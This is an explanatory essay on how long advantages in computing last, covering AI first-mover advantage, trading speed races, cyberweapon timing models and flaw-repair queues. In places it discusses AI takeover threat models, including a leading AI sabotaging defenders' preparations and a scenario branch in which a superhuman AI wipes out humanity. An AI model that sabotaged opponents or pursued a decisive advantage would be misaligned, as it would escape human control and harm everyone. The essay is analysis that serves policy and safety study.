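# How long advantages in computing last when rivals can respond quickly

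## What a computational advantage is and why its duration is disputed

A computational advantage is an ability that rivals lack and that comes from software, algorithms, data or processing speed. Examples include a trading program that reacts to price changes faster than any other, a government's knowledge of a secret flaw in a common operating system, and an AI model that outperforms all others. The holder needs little new physical equipment to use such an advantage, so it can usually act at once. It is harder to say how long the advantage will last, and people who write about AI and security disagree about this, largely because the answer affects whether the developer of a very advanced AI could turn a short lead into lasting power over everyone else.

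Advantages in computing are usually compared with advantages in technologies that take years to build. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme behind the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make a bomb of its own. Even with the stolen information, it had to build reactors. A program needs no comparable construction, so its owner can copy it onto a thousand existing machines in an afternoon. But a thief or an imitator can do the same, so rivals aren't held back by years of construction either.

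### The dispute in outline

Those who expect speed to favour the first mover stress how much a leader could do before anyone reacts. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company's next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work, might give its first owner a "splendid first cyber strike". His written testimony described this as a strike that leaves the enemy unable to respond with a cyber attack of its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead in AI, as saying that a lead of mere months could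 be decisive, because when progress is very rapid, months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a small early lead compounds into a much larger one.

The opposing view is that rivals and targets get faster too. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) states it most clearly. It replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one branch, a superhuman AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow without limit in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. For example, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find a great many flaws to exploit, but if software makers could also run it on their own code before release, he expects the attacker would find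 little that matters. Buterin concedes that this is more optimistic than the prevailing opinion among security specialists. The claim that such tools matter for both offence and defence is less contentious. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) makes the same point about current models' growing skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted that a rival with a trustworthy AI could prepare in time against any particular attack. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI might think of a plan the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a takeover, and the physical building it requires, would take years, so defenders six months behind would still be in time. Much of the disagreement is about whether a leader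 can do everything that matters inside computers. Six months is a very long time if so, but if the leader must at some stage build factories or weapons, that work is slow enough to give rivals time to respond.

The answer matters in practice even before anyone builds such a system. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race to AGI driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage. A mistaken belief about how long that advantage would last could lead states into this dangerous race.

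### Decisive strategic advantage

The term for the extreme outcome, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A country or company could have such an advantage without dominating the world, because it might be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it, or might try and fail. Whether a lead is large enough also depends on the period. The EA Forum's entry on the term (2020) notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

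Some later writers add a condition about time. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the advantage as the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This is much stronger than being able to win at one moment, and advocates of racing sometimes infer the stronger claim from the weaker one without argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Durable Lead Assumption", the belief that a temporary advantage in speed will turn into a permanent strategic position.

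It is also unclear how large the lead would have to be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that reaching one particular level would let an actor dominate rivals just one level below. But there may be no such level, and an actor might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could open such a gap, because a rival state could steal the leading model, and AI companies do not currently have the security to stop a well-resourced government.

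There is no agreed historical example of a decisive advantage to calibrate against. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States had such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also took part, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

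### Measuring a lead and the response to it

A clock-time lead is how long the runner-up needs to reach what the leader can do now. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do than the runner-up at a given moment, measured in ideas, index points or some other unit of ability. In an example from Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, one project holds 100 private ideas and another holds 10, so the first is 90 ideas ahead. If the second would need three years to get access to as many ideas as the first has today, the first is also three years ahead. Kokotajlo drew the distinction to correct his own earlier argument, because the two measures can move in opposite directions when everyone speeds up.

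Neither figure measures how long a particular advantage keeps working. That depends on the response time, which runs from an advantage's first use to the point where rivals have matched it or its targets have blocked it. A response has three steps, which can differ greatly in length: noticing that something has happened, devising an answer, and deploying that answer widely enough to matter. Suppose defenders take 300 days to notice an intrusion, 5 to write a repair and 60 to install it everywhere. An AI that writes the repair in an hour would save them less than 5 of those 365 days.

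Bostrom observes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the originator of an idea has a short effective monopoly even without secrecy or a patent, because copying and implementing the idea takes effort. He adds that a brief period of exclusive knowledge can be enough to make money by trading on it.

This happens fastest on financial exchanges. An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each security. When an incoming order meets the price of a standing offer, the exchange's computer matches the two, commonly filling the earliest offer first if several have the same price. Suppose the price of a stock-index future jumps. Standing offers to sell a fund that tracks the same index are then too cheap until their owners withdraw them. The first trader whose order arrives buys at the old price, and a trader a few millionths of a second later may get nothing.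 Profiting by reacting to public price information a fraction of a second before others update their prices is called latency arbitrage. Each race ends almost immediately, but a faster firm can keep winning races until competitors match its speed, and this longer period counts as the response time.

Software flaws have a slower cycle. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because the maker does not know of it. People find such flaws by reading code or by feeding a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes. They then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The maker may learn of the flaw from a researcher's report or from traces of an attack. The flaw may also come to light through rediscovery, when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already holds in secret. The maker then issues a patch, a software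 change that removes the flaw. A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, so users who delay may be in more danger after the release than before it.

Two probabilities affect when to use a secret exploit. Persistence is the chance that an unused attack method will still work in the next period, and stealth is the same chance for a method that has been used. Waiting risks losing a method with low persistence, but a method with low stealth is worth saving for an occasion important enough to justify losing it.

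Rivals respond more slowly still in cryptography. A cryptographic standard is a published method of encrypting or signing data that many manufacturers build into their products. Cryptanalysts attack it by looking for a way to recover the secret key, or forge a signature, with much less work than trying every possibility. Published attacks are often theoretical at first because they need too much computation, but they need less as others refine them. This gives users some warning, which they don't get if an agency finds a practical attack and keeps it secret. To replace a broken standard, specialists have to agree on a new algorithm, often after years of public scrutiny, and manufacturers then have to put it into browsers, bank cards and chips, some of which stay in service for decades. Even after the standard is replaced, an eavesdropper who recorded messages encrypted under the old one can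 still read them.

Rivals can respond to a leading AI model by obtaining a comparable one. They can train their own, steal the leader's, or train a cheaper system on the leader's outputs, which is known as distillation. Once somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, other rivals need little more than computers to run it on.

### What the holder gains

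A short-lived advantage may still be worth a great deal, and a simple sum helps to show why:

total gain = rate of gain × usable period + lasting gain

The usable period equals the response time if the holder uses the advantage continuously from the first day. The lasting gain is what the holder keeps after the advantage is gone, such as stolen data or access to a system. Trading profits also outlast the speed advantage that produced them, but those that build up daily belong in the first term, to avoid counting them twice.

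In an example with invented figures, an intruder exploits a flaw in a company's mail server. The intruder reads correspondence worth 10 units a day and, on the first day, also creates a hidden account, worth 300 units, that will survive the patch. If the company closes the flaw after 40 days, the intruder gains 10 × 40 + 300, or 700 units. If the company closes it after 20 days, the gain from correspondence falls from 400 to 200 while the account is still worth 300, for a total of 500. Halving the response time reduces the intruder's gain by less than a third. If better tools also let the intruder read twice as much each day, the total returns to 700.

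The intruder keeps the lasting gain here only because it secured it on the first day. If the hidden account had taken 30 days to prepare, a company that responded in 20 would have prevented it. A decisive strategic advantage depends almost entirely on this second term. The leader must turn a temporary ability into something permanent, such as a disarmed rival, before the response arrives, and faster rivals leave it less time to do so.

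The same division may affect how states behave. In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons can do harm only temporarily, that this limit differs in both degree and kind from that of other weapons, and that their lifespan depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the flaw. He suggests that this could explain why states have used them little compared with espionage tools. One plausible reason is that a spy keeps the stolen documents after the flaw is fixed, while a disrupted network usually recovers.

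### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Theorists can work out the conditions under which speed should favour the holder or the responder, but they cannot estimate from a model alone how long either takes. Researchers who study financial markets can measure this more easily because exchanges stamp each message with a precise time. They can reconstruct who won a race, by how much and for what profit, although the rules of an exchange are fixed and a winning trader cannot abolish the competition. For software flaws, researchers scan very large numbers of machines over the internet and record which still run a vulnerable version. Repeated scans give a good picture of how widely fixes have been deployed, but they miss machines behind company firewalls and cannot show how long someone knew of a flaw before it became public.

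In trials of AI tools, experimenters can control who has the tool and time how quickly it finds or repairs a flaw, but test systems rarely have the ageing equipment and short-staffed departments that delay repairs elsewhere. Case histories can follow an advantage over years or decades, from its discovery to whatever its holder kept in the end. But historians can study only the advantages that became known, and those that stayed secret longest are the most likely to be missing from the record.

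## Formal models of speed races and of attack and repair

Theorists have modelled speed races between traders separately from contests between software attackers and defenders, and the models differ on what happens when everyone gets faster. Traders who lose one race can enter another a moment later, because prices keep moving, and faster equipment leaves the total prize about the same. The holder of a secret software flaw may get only one good use out of it. When attackers and defenders both get faster, the result depends on which steps speed up and which stay slow.

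### Races to trade on public news

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled a security traded continuously on an exchange and a public signal that perfectly reveals its value. For example, the security could be a fund that tracks an index, and the signal could be the price of a future on that index. Everyone sees the signal at the same moment, and anyone who holds the security can sell it at its true value without cost. Since nobody has private information, one might expect competition to drive the gap between buying and selling prices to zero.

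The gap persists because each jump in the signal starts a race over out-of-date offers. The firm that made the offers, the liquidity provider, tries to withdraw them before its competitors can trade at the old price. Budish and colleagues call such trading sniping. If there are N equally fast firms, the liquidity provider wins the race one time in N and loses money the rest of the time. It recovers those losses by charging ordinary investors slightly more than the security is worth when they buy and paying them slightly less when they sell.

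With one simplification, that all jumps have the same size, the equilibrium takes only a few lines. Suppose investors make I trades a day and pay the liquidity provider a margin h on each. The signal jumps K times a day by an amount J, so a successful sniper gains J − h each time and the total prize is R = K(J − h) a day. Fast equipment costs each firm c a day. Firms keep entering until nobody earns more than the equipment costs:

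sniper: R/N = c

liquidity provider: I·h − R·(N − 1)/N = c

Combining the two equations gives

I·h = R = N·c

The extra amount that investors pay equals the sniping prize, and the industry spends all of it on speed. Budish and colleagues also conclude that every dollar firms spend on speed ultimately comes from investors.

Suppose investors make 900 trades a day and the signal jumps 100 times a day, by 10 cents each time. The equation 900h = 100(10 − h) gives a margin, h, of 1 cent. The prize is 100 × 9 cents, or $9 a day, so if fast equipment costs 90 cents a day, ten firms can break even.

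These equations include neither the speed of the equipment nor how long a stale price survives. If all ten firms install cables that are ten times faster, each opportunity vanishes sooner, but there are still 100 jumps a day and one firm still arrives first. If the new equipment costs twice as much, only five firms can break even, and the industry still spends $9 a day. Trading records fit this prediction. From 2005 to 2011, opportunities between one index future and its matching fund became much shorter, while the profit on each stayed roughly constant. All the firms would be better off if they agreed not to invest in speed, but any one firm would gain by breaking the agreement.

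The zero-profit condition describes the market after rivals have caught up. Until then, if only one firm has the fast equipment and the margin stays at 1 cent, that firm wins every race and makes $8.10 a day after costs. If competitors need 200 days to match it, the firm earns $1,620 over that period and breaks even afterward.

An exchange can end the race by changing its rules, whereas the race continues if competitors only get faster. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders over a short interval, such as one second, and then executing them together at a single price. A firm with a one-millisecond lead would benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond before the auction, so its lead would be worth a thousandth as much as in continuous trading. If several firms have seen the same news, they must also compete on price, which benefits investors.

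The model's simplifications limit comparisons with other technologies. It omits private information and the cost of holding stock, which also widen the gap between buying and selling prices, and it assumes that all firms can buy the same equipment. Most importantly, a firm that wins one trading race does not slow its competitors in the next, whereas someone who used an advantage to disable a rival's computers might prevent the rival from responding at all.

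### When to use a weapon that may expire

Some strategists thought that the owner of a perishable cyberweapon should save it for a great occasion, while others thought that the owner must use it or lose it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when each side is right. In their model, one attacker holds a means of exploiting a flaw in a target's computers and decides each year whether to use it. The decision depends on four quantities:

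- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by using the weapon this year. The attacker knows the current stakes and how likely various stakes are in future, but not when a particular occasion will come.
- Persistence, P, and stealth, S, are the chances of still having a working weapon next year after leaving it unused and after using it, respectively.
- The discount factor, w, is the present value of a gain of 1 a year from now. A value of 0.9 makes next year's dollar worth 90 cents today.

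The attacker chooses a threshold T and uses the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that they do so in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. The value of the weapon, V, is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The part multiplied by p covers a year in which the attacker uses the weapon, collects the gain and may still have a working weapon afterwards. The rest covers a year of waiting, in which the attacker gains nothing and keeps the weapon with probability P. Solving for V gives

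V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

A higher threshold raises the average gain but makes each use rarer. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, so that each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.1, which describes a weapon that rarely survives its first use. The formula gives these values for a weapon that lasts well while unused and for one that does not:

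| Use the weapon when the die shows at least | Value if persistence is 0.9 | Value if persistence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.32 |

At a persistence of 0.9, the attacker does best by waiting for a roll of 4 or more, and the weapon is worth about 4.55. If targets find and repair unused flaws faster, so that persistence falls to 0.3, the attacker should use the weapon at once whatever the roll, and its value drops to 3.85. Faster repair therefore makes the weapon less valuable and encourages its owner to use it early.

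Comparing the value of using the weapon with the value of waiting gives the same thresholds. Using it is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should act when the stakes are at least w(P − S)V. With a persistence of 0.9, the threshold is 3.27, so the attacker should act on a roll of 4 or more. With a persistence of 0.3, it is 0.69, so the attacker should act on any roll. If stealth equaled persistence, using the weapon would not increase the risk of losing it, and the attacker would have no reason to wait.

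This helps the defender only modestly, reducing the weapon's value by about 15 per cent. An attacker who strikes at every opportunity never depends on persistence, so lowering it further cannot push the value below 3.85. Even if the target always closed the flaw after a single attack, the weapon would still be worth 3.5, the average of one roll. Because the attacker starts the model with a working weapon, defenders who respond quickly can prevent later uses but not the first.

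Quick repair harms an attacker more when the attacker is waiting for a rare and very important occasion. Suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same discount factor and stealth, a fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the best threshold from 16 to 4 and the weapon's value from 18.6 to 11.8, a loss of more than a third. By contrast, criminals who sell stolen card numbers face stakes that hardly vary, so they should use a flaw immediately and for as long as it works. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, because a patient attacker may be saving a weapon for a more important occasion.

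In the model, when more people search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target, so persistence falls. Owners should then use their exploits sooner, and the price of an exploit should drop because there are more of them and each stays usable for less time. The same reasoning would apply if AI made the search cheaper.

One of the four historical cases that accompany the model is Stuxnet, the worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, and an attack that needs several flaws stops working once any one of them is fixed. If each of four flaws has an independent 0.9 chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is only 0.66. The designers also took great care to conceal the worm, which escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence and good stealth both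 favour early use, and the attackers do seem to have used it early.

The case that fits Axelrod and Iliev's model worst is China's halt to rare earth exports in September 2010, which did not involve software. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports at the time, and it stopped them after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China should have saved the threat, because it would have lasted for years if unused and was almost certain to be lost once used.

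Such cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since nobody outside the attacking government knows what that government believed about persistence or stealth. The authors suggest that China may have used its espionage tools when the stakes were modest because it expected the tools to expire soon or expected some targets not to notice, and either expectation would explain the behaviour.

Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that a cyberweapon keeps working after its first use until the target has noticed the attack and completed a repair. Many attackers therefore have little reason to replace their tools quickly. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which combines economic theory with evidence from two million attack signatures, concludes that people who attack the internet at large update their tools slowly, occasionally adding a few easy new exploits.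 They prefer to put off the work of deploying a new attack until they expect it to earn enough more than their existing ones.

The largest omission in Axelrod and Iliev's model is a second player. The target does not change its behaviour when it expects an attack, and it has no cyberweapons of its own. Axelrod and Iliev call for a version in which each side can attack the other. A government that feared losing its exploits in an opponent's first strike would have a further reason to use them early, which the single-attacker formula cannot account for.

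### Why some weapons expire sooner than others

Persistence and stealth vary widely between weapons. Smeets offers six propositions to explain why, covering the type of flaw, the means of access, the payload (the part of the program that does the spying or damage), and the characteristics of attacker and defender. Ordinary software flaws tend to be among the shortest-lived, since the maker can send every customer a new version over the internet, whereas the owner of a faulty chip may have to replace the machine. A payload that wipes disks is noticed immediately, while one that copies documents may go unnoticed. As Axelrod and Iliev also note, the same exploit will have lower stealth and persistence against an organisation that watches its network and installs patches promptly.

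Smeets argues that short lifespans favour great powers. The most natural reason seems to be that replacing expired weapons costs money every year, even if each attack costs little. The low cost of an attack is why cyberweapons are often said to help weak states and small groups. On the die-roll figures, a state that wants ten working exploits in reserve must find an average of one replacement a year if persistence is 0.9, and seven if it is 0.3. A large intelligence agency might manage seven, but a small one probably could not. However, rich states also have more computers to defend.

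He thinks that short lifespans also affect alliances and budgets. They change states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations, presumably because an ally who uses a shared exploit carelessly can make it useless for everyone. They also require a different pattern of funding than conventional weapons do, because a government can keep an aircraft for decades but has to keep paying people to find new flaws.

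### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

The weapon-timing model takes the rate of repair as given. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They argued that this can help attackers at first and defenders later, which they called offensive-then-defensive scaling. Searching for software flaws is one of their main examples.

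A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and the software's maker search it independently, each finding any given flaw with probability q. The maker repairs whatever it finds. Attackers can then use the flaws that they have found and the maker has missed, which number on average

100 × q × (1 − q)

If the attackers and the maker each find a tenth of 100 flaws, the attackers have 9 they can use. That number rises to 25 if each side finds half, then falls to 9 if each finds nine-tenths and to about 1 if each finds 99 per cent. After a little searching, the two sides have mostly found different flaws, so the attackers can use nearly everything they discover, but once both have searched thoroughly, the maker has already removed most of what the attackers find.

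The maker benefits when the two searches overlap. Two sides running the same AI tool would tend to find the same flaws, but attackers with a different method might keep finding a class of flaw that the maker's tools always miss, and more searching by the maker would not help with that class. Equal investment is also hard to define in practice. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reports that estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn reviews nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about which side AI will help.

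The calculation also assumes that nobody writes new code, but real programs change constantly. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that found more than 400 serious problems in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012. They say the supply of undiscovered flaws is continually renewed because new versions add flaws along with features.

When the supply renews itself, the timing of each search matters more than how many flaws the two sides have found in total. Suppose both sides start looking for a new flaw on the day the software is released, and each needs a random time averaging m days to find it. (The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which means that each side has the same chance of finding the flaw on any day, however long it has already looked.) After the maker finds the flaw, it needs a further D days to write a patch and get users to install it.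 The chance that attackers find the flaw before users are safe is

1 − ½e^(−D/m)

and the average time for which attackers have a usable flaw, counting zero when they find it too late, is

D + (m/2)e^(−D/m)

If attackers and defenders each take an average of 100 days to find a new flaw, and repair and deployment take another 30, attackers find 63 per cent of flaws before the fix is deployed, and the average exposure is 67 days per flaw. If AI cuts both searches to 10 days but repair and deployment still take 30, attackers find about 98 per cent of flaws before the fix is deployed, but the average exposure falls to just over 30 days. Attackers therefore have more flaws to use but less time to use each one. Even faster searching would hardly reduce the exposure, because repair and deployment already account for nearly all of it.

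This favours an attacker who can do lasting damage in a day over one who needs months of quiet access. Searching new code before release, as in Vitalik Buterin's example, would largely remove the attacker's opportunity, but it would help less with the large amount of software already in use.

### Backlogs in repair

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, represents repair as a queue. Newly found flaws arrive like customers, and an organisation's staff and automated tools can serve only so many of them a month. Let U be the number of hidden flaws in a system, λ the fraction that ordinary methods find each month, and k the factor by which AI speeds up discovery. Only a share θ of the findings are genuine flaws that need action. If staff can repair μ flaws a month, the backlog stays under control over a short period as long as

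θ × k × λ × U < μ

The critical acceleration factor is the value of k at which arrivals just equal repair capacity:

critical k = μ / (θ × λ × U)

A company with 1,000 hidden flaws might ordinarily find 2 per cent of them a month and need to repair half of those, or 10 a month. If its staff can handle 30, the critical factor is 3. A tool that finds flaws five times as fast will create 50 necessary repairs a month, and a backlog will grow.

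Faghani distinguishes this early surge from the long run. Suppose the company's programmers introduce 20 new flaws a month, a rate that discovery just matched before the AI tool arrived. The tool gradually drains the stock of old flaws. Discoveries fall below 30 a month after about seven months, when the backlog has reached roughly 60, and staff working at full capacity clear the backlog by about month 16. In the end the company has 10 spare repairs a month again, because it cannot go on finding more flaws than its programmers create. But if the programmers also use AI and introduce flaws four times as fast, discoveries settle at 40 a month and the backlog never stops growing. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how much flawed code people write, and the speed of discovery matters mainly during the transition.

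A backlog is also more dangerous because staff who receive more reports than they can assess become worse at picking out the urgent ones. Attackers may develop exploits faster too, which leaves users exposed for longer. If a repair takes 30 days and attackers need 20 days after discovery to build an exploit, users are exposed for 10 days. Halving the attackers' time to 10 days doubles the exposure to 20 days.

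Intruders can also move from one machine to another. Faghani models an organisation as a network whose links might be shared passwords or administrators' accounts. An intrusion spreads if the links, weighted by the number of unrepaired flaws at the receiving end, are strong enough for it to outpace containment. A small backlog of repairs in a tightly connected network can therefore be more dangerous than a large one in a network divided into separate segments.

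He simulated a network of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with AI making discovery eight times faster and a few highly connected hubs linking the rest. He scored risk by how much of the important systems intruders controlled, with higher scores meaning more control. The score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with segmentation, which he modelled by weakening every link by 60 per cent, and 0.623 with both. The measures ranked the same by the size of the spreading intrusion, which was 0.548 with both, 0.587 with doubled repair, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.838 with no additional defence.

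These results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that segmentation can reduce the spread more than faster repair in networks dominated by hubs. In the reported simulation of such a network, doubled repair did much better. The comparison also depends on how much each measure costs, and doubling a repair team may cost a very different amount from cutting links by 60 per cent. The simulated attackers were also overwhelming from the start, taking a fifth of the system, weighted by importance, within about two and a half of the 70 steps under all three defences. Faghani describes the study as synthetic and its results as qualitative. He did not fit the model to any real organisation, so the scores do not estimate any actual company's risk.

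### Discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) combines a repair queue with a growing population of attackers. It treats the attackers on each flaw as a branching process, a model biologists use for populations in which each individual may produce others. Each active attacker attracts new attackers to the flaw at a constant rate, for instance because word of a successful method spreads, and eventually exploits the flaw and leaves. The growth rate, κ, is the rate of attraction minus the rate of leaving. Other attackers arrive independently.

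Defenders first have to discover the flaw, which they do at rate δ. It then joins a queue for repair. If staff can repair μ flaws per unit of time and new ones appear at rate γ, a discovered flaw leaves the queue at an effective rate of μ − γ, because the staff have other flaws to deal with. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

This happens because a few flaws survive for an exceptionally long time. The chance that a flaw remains undiscovered at time t shrinks in proportion to e^(−δt), while the expected number of attackers on it grows in proportion to e^(κt). If κ is larger than δ, attackers multiply faster than old flaws disappear, and the rare survivors contribute so many exploits that the average is infinite. Slow patching has the same effect. Most flaws still attract few exploits. The number of attackers and computers is finite, so the infinite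 average is best read as a warning that a handful of neglected flaws would account for most of the damage.

Cosandal and colleagues start from a case in which attackers grow at 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed attacker growth, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. AI then doubles the rate at which attackers attract others and the rate at which they arrive, both from 0.4 to 0.8. It also doubles the defenders' discovery rate, to 0.50, and their repair capacity, from 1 to 2. Effective patching rises to 1.20, because new flaws keep appearing at 0.8. But attacker growth rises to 0.55, which is above the discovery rate, and the average number of exploits becomes unbounded. Discovery has replaced patching as the weaker defence, so more patching staff would not help.

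They also find the best way to split a fixed defensive budget between discovery and patching, assuming that a unit of money raises either rate by the same amount. Making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate minimises exploits and lets defenders withstand the fastest attacker growth they can on that budget. A company with excellent scanners and a long repair queue should therefore move money to repair, while one whose patchers are waiting for work should move money to discovery.

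The finding that equal acceleration can hurt defenders depends heavily on what stays fixed. Cosandal and colleagues hold constant the rate at which an attacker exploits a flaw and leaves (0.25 in their example), so attackers arrive and recruit twice as fast but take as long as before to finish. If that rate doubled too, attacker growth would be 0.30, well below both defensive rates, and their formula gives an average of about 6.6 exploits instead of 34. If new flaws also appeared twice as fast, every process would run at twice its former speed and the average would be 34 again. In this model, speeding up every process equally changes only the pace, so any advantage to one side comes from some processes speeding up less than others.

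In an alternative version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in each flaw, so their numbers eventually decline and the average number of exploits remains finite even when defenders are slow. Which version is more realistic probably varies from flaw to flaw. Simulations of at least a million flaws for each setting agree closely with the equations. This confirms the algebra, but the rates are illustrative and do not come from any organisation's records. Faghani suggests that companies could estimate similar quantities from their repair tickets and release schedules. Until someone does, the equations show which rates to compare, but a company cannot use them to determine whether its defences are above or below the threshold.

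## Arguments over whether faster progress shortens or strengthens a lead

A model of one exploit can treat the general pace of technology as fixed, but the dispute over a decisive first mover in AI is about how a change in that pace would affect the lead. If all research runs ten or a hundred times faster, the leader might pull away, or its rivals might catch up ten or a hundred times sooner. Which happens depends mainly on how much of the leader's progress its rivals share and whether copying speeds up as much as invention.

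### Takeoff speed and the number of competing projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the gap between the leading project and the next one, which he expects to be between a few months and a few years. If takeoff lasts a few days, a project six months ahead will finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. On this reasoning, faster progress helps the leader, as long as the burst happens inside one project.

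The economist Robin Hanson doubts that faster progress would strengthen a lead. In a 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes mostly from many modest improvements across the economy, so developers who trade and share their work should outpace one who builds everything alone. Developers would still share improvements in a faster economy, and the leader would have to improve faster than everyone else combined to strengthen its lead.

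Takeoff speed may also depend on when takeoff happens. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, the resulting progress will probably be rapid and come largely from software, which raises the risk that one laboratory or government gains a decisive advantage. Better chip designs and more chip factories can also improve AI, but they take longer and are more likely to drive a takeoff that starts in the 2040s.

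### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted most of the case for shared progress but argued that one project could still come to dominate. He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In such a world, Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

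He began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived, and fighter aircraft facing opponents 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster.

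Kokotajlo thought a one-year gap between the best technology project and the second best was normal, especially for projects with very large budgets. The leading project could also stay ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. In his model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that has been published. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead of every other, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. This was his answer to the objection that a leader must out-invent everyone else combined.

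Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past its customs officers. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better, since a company leaks less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. The company could also put off selling its discoveries. DeepMind's parent company, for example, was then covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year.

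The historical premise is weaker than it looks. An army sent back 30 years would no longer have its own economy to supply fuel, steel and spare parts, and the industry of the time might not be able to replace them. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with an enormous technological advantage and still failed politically. The 30-year figure also comes from great powers, which start with a large share of the world's resources. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and its spending would have to double about 17 times to equal it.

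### The mistake about hoarded ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo later found a different error, which he says none of the commenters had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had shown only that a hoarding project gets further ahead in ideas, but had treated this as a growing lead in time.

If the leader has D ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains v ideas a year, the clock-time lead is

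D / v years

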